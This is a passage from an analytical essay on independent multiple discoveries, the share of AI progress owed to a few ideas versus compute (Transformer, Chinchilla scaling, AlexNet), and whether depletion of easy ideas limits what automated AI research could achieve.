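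The model fits cases with few discoverers fairly well. Of Merton's 264 cases, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The model predicts 184, 61 and 15 at *m* = 1. But 11 of Merton's cases had six or more discoverers, and the model predicts fewer than one. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports the same kind of long tail in four data sets, including Merton's and Simonton's.

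The most likely reason is that *m* varies from one idea to another, because researchers crowd into popular problems and overlook obscure ones. If *m* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, researchers miss half of all possible discoveries, and half of those they make are multiples. Some large multiples may also not be independent. Nine people have claims to the telescope, for example, but Galileo built his after hearing about a Dutch one.

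Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. A long tail only weakly supports this, because it implies that *m* is low for many ideas, and researchers can easily miss ideas with a low *m*.

The model also doesn't account for news of a discovery spreading. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies it to mathematical proofs and assumes that researchers work in isolation, which was roughly true of mathematicians on opposite sides of the Cold War. Elsewhere, most people stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it. The number of multiples therefore depends on how fast news travels as well as on how many people were close to a solution.

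### How common multiples are

Lists of multiples leave out discoveries that nobody else was close to making, so they can't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that avoid this problem by starting from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project, which implies a risk of roughly 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, among protein structures, which biologists deposit confidentially before they publish. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about one for every 5,000 patents.

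Clancy uses the research figures to calculate that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Merton's claim about *all* discoveries is therefore probably wrong. Most papers have no rival, though often only because nobody else thought the question was worth their time.

Important ideas attract more researchers. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from what biologists knew before starting work on it, and found that far more teams worked on the most promising proteins. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, which would lower the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years to 12%.

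That reasoning applies only if researchers can see beforehand that an idea will matter. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance became clear only afterwards. The Cold War provides examples of how long a community can go without an idea. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

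### Value added as time saved

If other people would have found an idea later, its discoverer added only the value of having it sooner. If the idea is worth *v* a year while it is in use, and someone else would have found it *D* years later, the first discoverer added *v* · *D*. For an idea that stays in use for 50 years and would otherwise have been found two years later, this is 4% of the total value.

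We can estimate *D* from the rate at which other people would find the idea. If that rate is a constant *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years. A 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year implies an average wait of about 40 years, a 10% chance about ten years, and a 50% chance less than a year and a half.

So the value that discoverers add can be much more equal than the value of their ideas. Suppose one idea is 100 times as valuable as another and attracts 50 times as many equally capable searchers. The wait for the next discoverer is then a fiftieth as long, so finding the more valuable idea adds only twice as much value as finding the other. This applies only to ideas that look promising in advance. If nobody recognises the more valuable idea's promise, it attracts no extra searchers, and finding it adds the full 100 times as much.

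Being far ahead of everyone else doesn't always add much either. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity to a local scientific society in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Biology gained little from his 35-year lead because hardly anyone had taken up his work.

Simultaneous discoveries also help to separate the value of a finding from the advantages of whoever published it. Michaël Bikard searched the medical literature for pairs of papers that are regularly cited together, and found 10,927 likely "twins", many of them printed back to back in the same journal. Such pairs are natural experiments, because if two papers from different laboratories report the same finding, any large difference in their later success must have a cause other than the finding itself. Hill and Stein compared teams that had finished the same work, and found that the team that published second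 typically received only about 20% fewer citations than the first, so most of the credit did not depend on publishing first.

### The ideas behind the Transformer

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. Most translation systems then used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer processes all the words at once and uses a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from them.

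Other researchers had already published most of the parts:

- In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could look back at the relevant words of the original sentence.
- In December 2015, He and colleagues introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable. Srivastava and colleagues had published a more complicated version seven months earlier.
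- In 2016, Cheng and colleagues used self-attention inside a recurrent network.
- In June 2016, Parikh and colleagues dropped recurrence altogether. Their small network compared pairs of sentences using only attention and simple feed-forward layers, and it outperformed recurrent networks.
- In May 2017, five weeks before the Transformer, Gehring and colleagues published a translation network that replaced recurrence with convolutions, which process neighbouring words together.

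Vaswani and colleagues ran several attention operations side by side, stacked the layers into a deep general-purpose network, and showed that it worked on translation, one of the field's most important tests. The design is enormously valuable because today's language models depend on it, but how much of that value they added depends on how long everyone else would have needed to find it. One team had shown a year earlier that attention could work without recurrence, and another had just built a competing translator that processed words in parallel. It seems reasonable to guess that the design would otherwise have arrived one to three years later. Even if it saves a great deal of compute, its discoverers added only the savings from those years.

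This is weaker evidence than a true multiple, because nobody else published the same design in 2017. The teams were not fully independent either, since Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both the June 2016 paper and the Transformer paper. And a list of precursors always makes the last step look easy, because it leaves out the hundreds of combinations that researchers tried or might have tried without success. But researchers could have kept improving convolutional and recurrent networks in the meantime, which would have made a delay less harmful.

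### Rare rivals and loose matches

The people who reach a discovery at the same time may all have rare ability. Cook, Levin, Karp and Edmonds were not typical mathematicians, and neither were Newton and Leibniz.

Counting multiples can't show whether many people or only a few could have made a discovery, because the share of multiples the Poisson model predicts depends almost entirely on *m*, the number of people multiplied by each person's chance of success. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of making a discovery, 41.8% of the discoveries made will be multiples. If only ten people could make it but each has a 10% chance, the figure is 40.5%. No historical list is accurate enough to distinguish these two cases.

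Multiples do rule out the most extreme form of step 2, in which a discovery needed one particular person. Some co-discoverers also had modest standing in the field. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and a mathematician and an entomologist did so again in 1905 and 1907. Merton believed in genius, but he thought it meant doing the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists. This resembles the physicist in the previous section whose best paper would typically match the best from about 80 median colleagues. Such a person can save the world a great deal of time across many discoveries, but few of those discoveries would have been lost without them.

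Discoveries counted as simultaneous also often differ in content. Ogburn and Thomas credit five people with the conservation of energy. The historian Thomas Kuhn objected that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". He thought various experiments and concepts appeared quickly and in some disorder, and scientists soon combined them into the theory. Modern counts can also rely on loose definitions. The definition in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) covers independent discoveries, but also cases in which the same authors spread one breakthrough over several papers.

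In mathematics, it is easier to tell whether two people found the same thing. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman independently proved a conjecture from 1926, both using the same inequality from geometry. One discovery can also replace another without being identical to it. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave different but equivalent accounts of what a procedure can compute. Li and colleagues argue that science would still have advanced if Church's version had prevailed. That is probably right, although engineers might have taken longer to see the use of Church's symbols, because Turing's imaginary machine was much closer to a real computer.

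### What AI could bring forward

The date of a discovery depends on when its prerequisites are ready and how long someone then takes to make it. AI can bring the date forward only by supplying missing prerequisites or by making the discovery sooner once they exist.

Suppose the prerequisites for a discovery will take ten years, and somebody will then make it after two more years on average. If AI multiplies the number of capable searchers by ten, the two-year wait shrinks to about ten weeks and the total falls from 12 years to 10.2. If AI instead halves the time needed for the prerequisites, the total falls to seven years. In a crowded field, the discovery soon follows the prerequisites, so even an AI with extraordinary insight would save little time unless it also sped up the prerequisites. Some of that work is physical, such as building a telescope or following patients for years, and insight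 does little to speed it up.

The wait can also be very long. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, notes that the science and technology behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Yet two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, had the same idea at about the same time. Something had presumably changed shortly before, perhaps because physicists had gained experience with microwaves from wartime radar. AI could find an idea like this decades sooner if it tried combinations that nobody was paying attention to. But an early result helps only if somebody can use it. Camille Jordan published most of an important theorem about symmetry groups in 1870, and mathematicians overlooked it for over a century because they had little use for it.

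The prerequisites for a discovery need not be breakthroughs. Whitty describes a theorem in algebra for which three independent proofs appeared around 2003. All three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had completed in 1987. An AI system that could produce such classifications, but could not identify their uses, would have let the three mathematicians start earlier. This is a problem for step 4 of the rare-ability argument, because automating the groundwork can lead to an earlier discovery even if completing the discovery still needs a gifted person. A system that also identified what the classification made possible could have saved most of the 16 years before the proofs appeared.

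## Compute and being first to try an idea at scale

Researchers can have all the ideas they need for a new AI method and still lack a computer large enough to show that it works. Much of the value of the field's most valuable ideas may therefore come from the computers that ran them, and much of their discoverers' fame may come from having had such computers first. But it isn't obvious that a few ideas produced most of the progress in AI.

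### Many small gains or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, with an occasional bigger one. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of locomotives since about 1800. The performance of the best one available didn't improve perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Hanson also pointed out that citations are about equally concentrated in every academic field, so AI isn't obviously an exception. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a large step, but thought computer science had produced steps of that size for 70 years.

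The citation evidence is weak. If researchers in every field give the best paper of the year a similar share of their citations, the distribution will look the same whether that paper was slightly better than the rest or a thousand times better. Hanson also expected human-level AI to take at least another century, which now looks far too long. But his second point, that a big insight usually needs many small ones to make it work, holds up better.

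AI research has a better measure of value than citations, called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one, the gain is 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this measure to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over the whole period, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better methods did.

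Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain arrives regularly, so its regularity is only weak evidence for the steady stream of useful ideas that Hanson would expect. In their main model, progress is a fixed percentage improvement each year, the same for every laboratory and for models of every size. Versions in which the benefit of extra compute changed over time fitted the data almost as well.

Ho has since written for Epoch AI about the problems with such estimates. One is that laboratories differ in the quality of their methods, and Parker Whitfill has argued that allowing for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Another is that nobody can identify enough good ideas to explain the estimated progress. Ho's current best guess is that progress in methods and data cuts the compute needed tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million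 times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing ideas, and they revised their figures in November 2026. They started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Then they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They chose a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version of the model could reach.

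No single component made a large difference:

- Normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a manageable size. Doing it before each processing step instead of after gave a gain of 1.87.
- AdamW, a newer training algorithm, gave a gain of 1.67 over the older stochastic gradient descent.
- Rotary encoding, a way of telling the network where each word stands in the text, gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, gave 1.17.
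- Changing how the size of the training steps varies over time made a difference of less than 5%.

Even these figures are too high, because the value of an idea depends on which other ideas are already in use. Gundlach and colleagues also restored four old components at once, to approximate the original Transformer of 2017. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Each old component does badly among new ones, so testing components separately counts part of the same gain several times.

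Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that most language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They took estimates from other studies for three improvements they could not test themselves: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The four factors multiply to about 76, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

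### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute the more of it people use. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted the curve

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−*a*),

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *a* sets how quickly the remaining loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

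To see what this small difference does, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with *C* operations. The ratio between the two amounts of compute is proportional to

*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39.

So each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the unavoidable minimum, and 29-fold at the harder target of 2.5 above it. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The gain from later refinements changes little, if at all, with compute. The imitation of the 2017 Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's.

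Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule which implied that someone with ten times as much compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. In the version Gundlach and colleagues use, the same person should use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text.

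According to their formula, switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's gives the following gains.

| Training compute (operations) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

A laboratory that could afford only 10^19 operations would have seen no benefit from Chinchilla's rule, however clever its staff.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute budget of a leading model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to divide up the total gain.

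| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other measured innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues, and better data or many small innovations may explain the difference.

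This is good evidence for step 1 of the rare-ability argument as applied to AI, since two ideas account for most of the progress. But it also shows that compute created most of their value. In the small experiments, the 2017 design was only about six times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress of the period amounts to perhaps a factor of 20 at a budget of 10^16 operations. By comparison, under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of 32 over ten years.

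Part of the apparent stream of new ideas was therefore an old idea running on bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of the series relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays constant at a factor of two.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 depends on extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the loss at that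 point, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total.

Another weakness is that a better-tuned LSTM might have a better exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. But they trained every model on passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have made the LSTM look better than it would on longer passages, because recurrent networks have trouble retaining information from much earlier in a passage.

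Other innovations may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20, both far above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. If either estimate is right, compute matters even more than they thought, and at least three ideas belong on the list of important ones.

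Better data may matter more than any of these ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building models and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering web pages more carefully, for example by training a program to predict which pages will help a model.

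The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and they chose the best division between parameters and text for every recipe. Their design therefore leaves out both changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Between such changes, progress may come mostly from the patient engineering Hanson has in mind. Patel and Han warn, though, that filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

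Patel and Han also argue that better model recipes mainly allowed companies to use more compute, rather than saving it. In large training runs, memory runs out, calculations become unstable, and machines sit idle waiting for each other. Many innovations removed these obstacles. If a 2023 model would have failed to train without dozens of these fixes, the Transformer's gain of 352 depended on every one of them, although the table attributes almost none of the gain to them. This is Hanson's second point, and it counts against step 4 in the same way as Kleidman's classification in algebra, because the big ideas needed the routine work.

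### The same network, 23 years apart

AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, was of a kind that already existed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 18.9% of the test pictures, which was much better than any earlier result.

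In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network similar to AlexNet to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Both networks were convolutional, meaning that they detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, and both learned by backpropagation. The main difference was size. LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.3 million images.

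Ho and colleagues mention an experiment that helps separate the effect of size from that of ideas. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network as closely as he could. The original had taken three days to train on a workstation, but his version took about 90 seconds on his laptop. It misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Without making the network bigger, Karpathy then applied ideas from the following 33 years, including a newer training algorithm and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The number of errors fell to 32.

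After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A tiny Transformer for images did worse than the old design, and ideas such as residual connections matter mainly in much larger networks. Training on about seven times as many images reduced the errors further, to 24. Karpathy concluded that someone who travelled back to 1989 with this knowledge would soon need more computing power.

Reading digits is an easy task, and an error rate of 4% left little room for improvement, so the newer ideas might have helped more on a harder task. But the experiment agrees with the language-model results. Three decades of ideas gave a moderate benefit at the original scale, and some of the most celebrated ones gave none.

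Karpathy gives much of the credit for AlexNet to little-known people such as the engineers who made chips faster and the workers who labelled the photographs, and describes the three researchers' part as "final assembly". That understates their work a little, since they also had to write a very fast program for training the network. Still, if an old idea starts to work once computers reach a certain size, the first team to try it at that size will make a famous discovery where a team trying it ten years earlier would have failed.

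### Ideas that suit the machines

The long delay between the two networks had a lot to do with the computers available. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, but neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications, which a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processors, or GPUs, can do this because video games need it too. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

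According to Hooker, researchers had already argued in a series of essays in the early 1980s that neural networks would require massively parallel machines. Engineers built several parallel computers over the next two decades, mostly for other approaches to AI, but none found enough customers to survive. Hardware that suited neural networks eventually came from an industry that had no interest in them.

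Hooker also gives capsule networks as an example of an idea that may be losing the lottery now. They were introduced in 2017 to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that AI researchers use. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so nobody is likely to build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that chip designers, who now optimise for Transformers, may neglect alternatives that would be better in the long run.

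Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might be a bad idea on any machine. There is also some skill in winning the hardware lottery. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can anticipate new kinds of hardware and write methods for them before the hardware is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But an idea's success is poor evidence of its discoverer's ability if it depended on demand for video game hardware.

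### Somebody still had to make the bet

Researchers with enough compute still have to invent the method that uses it. Many laboratories could have afforded the hardware for AlexNet, and researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs since about 2004, yet only one team produced AlexNet. Making up for a worse scaling exponent by buying more compute is also very expensive. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, matching a leading 2023 Transformer with an LSTM would take 3,360 times as much compute. They cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year, so this is five to six years of growth, during which the users of Transformers would also have made progress.

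Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, thinks ideas are about to matter more again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He runs a company that depends on this prediction being right, but his account of the years up to 2025 fits the evidence. The Transformer dates from the first age of research, and companies collected most of its value during the age of scaling.

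AI needed new ideas, but having them may not have required rare ability. The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, argues that neural network research had plenty of great ideas but lacked results. Residual networks, for example, already existed in some form in the 1980s and made no difference. Gwern accepts that with the right techniques, people could have built impressive systems on the supercomputers of the time. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, which were too expensive to run on supercomputers. Gwern doubts that anybody is clever enough to find the right techniques without trial and error, or to prove in advance that they will work.

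Gwern adds that the methods that benefit most from scale often do worst without it. On small computers, a researcher can beat them by building human knowledge into a program, so these methods lose funding and nobody learns how good they could become. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio therefore persisted with neural networks despite most of the available results. Someone who happened to back the one unpopular method that scaled could look like a visionary through luck alone. Supporters of neural networks had some reason for their choice, since the brain is a massively parallel network, but they could not have known that the approach would succeed within their careers.

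More compute also makes a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and nobody could overlook an improvement that large. With the computers of 2012, a similarly bad attempt might have shown no improvement. Noticing the idea would therefore have taken unusual judgement in 2012 but very little in 2026.

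### Why more minds do not remove the limit

If an advantage appears only at scale, finding it requires large tests. Suppose that method A has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at every scale. Method B has a gain of only 0.8 at 10^18 operations, which makes it worse than existing methods, but its gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. A does better in a test at 10^18 operations, but B is ahead at 10^20 with a gain of 1.8, and at 10^25 its gain is about 14. A laboratory that tests every idea at 10^20 operations will notice B, but it can run only a hundredth as many tests as it could at 10^18 with the same compute.

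A researcher can sometimes avoid the large test by running several small ones and measuring the trend. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs of an old type, which was enough to show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale but not how large it becomes, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. Trends can also reverse. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good judgement about which trends to trust lets a researcher learn more from the same compute, but somebody eventually has to pay for the large run.

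Getting the full value of an idea also requires enough compute. Forethought used an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have grown from 2017 to 2025 if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 with the compute that companies actually used, but the same ideas would have raised it by a factor of only 155 at constant compute, with nearly all of that gain coming from the Transformer.

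This limit applies to both human and AI researchers. A genius who thought of Chinchilla's rule with only 10^19 operations to work with would have gained nothing from it, and neither would a million AI researchers sharing the same computer. If automated research disappoints because of this limit, step 4 of the rare-ability argument will be partly right, but a lack of rare ability won't have caused the disappointment.

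How tight the limit is depends on how much progress researchers can make without larger training runs. Some work seems to escape it, at least in part. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements in data are the sort that automated researchers could find by simple testing. Some undiscovered methods may also give large gains at the current scale, although Ho suspects that these are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. Forethought adds that larger computers may make new kinds of methods worthwhile, so the past is an uncertain guide to what researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's.

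Ho has become more doubtful that automated research would set off runaway progress without more compute, but does not rule it out. Ho gives about a 15% chance to an efficiency improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold within a year. Progress of that kind would require a great many discoveries that are useful on existing computers, but the two ideas that contributed most between 2012 and 2023 got most of their value from larger computers.

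## When a valuable idea really is hard to reach

Even with enough compute, the best remaining ideas might be too hard for AI to find. A defender of the rare-ability argument can support this claim without inferring an idea's difficulty from its value. Suppose value and difficulty were unrelated when a field began. Researchers look for ideas that seem valuable and find the easy ones first, so most of the valuable ideas that remain are hard. If an AI system could find only easy ideas, researchers would already have found the best of those.

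### What earlier researchers leave behind

Suppose a field starts with 1,000 possible ideas. A hundred are valuable, at 100 units each, and the other 900 are worth one unit each. Half of each group are easy to reach and half are hard to reach. Over several decades, researchers find the following numbers of ideas.

| Kind of idea | At the start | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable and easy | 50 | 45 | 5 |
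| Valuable and hard | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary and easy | 450 | 135 | 315 |
| Ordinary and hard | 450 | 18 | 432 |

Half of the valuable ideas were hard to reach at the start, but 89% of the valuable ideas that remain are hard. Among ordinary ideas, the hard share has risen only to 58%. An AI system that could reach every easy idea and no hard one could have captured half of the total value at the start. Now it could reach 40% of the remaining ideas, which hold only about 16% of the remaining value.

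This result depends on researchers recognising value in advance. If they had searched without regard to value, they would have found the same share of easy valuable ideas as of easy ordinary ones, and the remaining valuable ideas would be no harder to reach than the remaining ordinary ones. Easy ideas whose importance nobody can foresee are therefore not used up faster than ordinary ones, and some may still be left.

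Fields also gain new ideas when someone builds a better instrument or a larger computer. If 100 new ideas become possible, in the same proportions as the original 1,000, the number of ideas left grows by only an eighth, but the number of valuable easy ideas doubles from five to ten. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute was one such idea, since it had no value on small computers.

Finally, people have used up the ideas that people find easy. If difficulty for AI were unrelated to difficulty for humans, an AI system able to reach half of all ideas would on average still get half of the remaining value. The argument therefore depends on humans and machines finding the same ideas hard. They probably do to some extent, but AI systems already find some things easy that people find hard, and vice versa.

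### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence of depletion comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Chip makers have kept up with Moore's law for half a century, but doing so takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also cites figures for American crops. Yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found a similar decline in research productivity in Germany and China.

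These figures fit a shortage of easy ideas, but they don't show that later ideas required rarer ability. In Kortum's model of research as a search, even equally able researchers improve on the best idea so far less often as a field ages. The chip industry kept up its old pace by employing 18 times as many people, and the number with rare ability presumably didn't grow as much. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a new era of rapid growth requires only more researchers, and possibly better ones. AI could supply a great many of these researchers.

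Bloom and colleagues may also have measured something other than ideas. They infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops people from using new ideas looks like a shortage of them. For example, plant breeders might develop better seeds every year while farmers keep buying the old ones. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead and found that US firms now get more of them from each unit of research input. Asterisk's essay, which describes an earlier version of their study, reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled since 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to the essay, growth slowed because less productive firms gained market share at the expense of more productive ones.

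Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers ignores the delay between research and its benefits. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years and then gradually loses its value. When the number of researchers is growing, much of the benefit of their work is still to come, so the calculation makes them look less productive than they are.

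Neither objection explains the chip figures very well. Transistor density doesn't depend on which firms gain market share, and half a century is long enough for most delayed effects to appear. Patent counts can mislead because they also rise if firms patent a larger share of their inventions. Depletion is probably real in some fields, but the evidence that it affects the whole economy is weaker than it first looked.

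It may also be weaker in AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that it has probably grown faster than the research effort needed to improve it. But the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that part of that growth came from running the same ideas on larger computers, so the estimate may overstate what researchers contributed. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that close to half of all classes of algorithm had barely become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. So some problems have far more reachable improvements than others. Some algorithms may have stopped improving because they are already close to the best possible, in which case greater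 ability would not help.

Forecasters measure the strength of depletion with a number *r*, which is how many times the value of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI systems that do AI research can make progress accelerate. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put *r* at about 4. They report that Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Doubling cumulative effort would make AI labour 16 times as valuable if *r* is 4, and 2.3 times as valuable if *r* is 1.2.

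### A robot in an apple tree

A field can have many ideas left that AI cannot yet reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model this case in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Iyer and a co-author relied on this model. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and AI agents pick them faster than people do but can't reach the high ones.

Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agents' reach, *H* the money spent on people and *A* the money spent on agents. The rates *r* and *s* set how fast spending on people and on agents finds apples that nobody has picked yet. (This *r* has nothing to do with the forecasters' *r*.) Then

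share of apples left = *λ* · *e*^(−*rH* − *sA*) + (1 − *λ*) · *e*^(−*rH*).

The first term counts the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second counts the high apples, which only people can pick, so spending on agents doesn't affect it.

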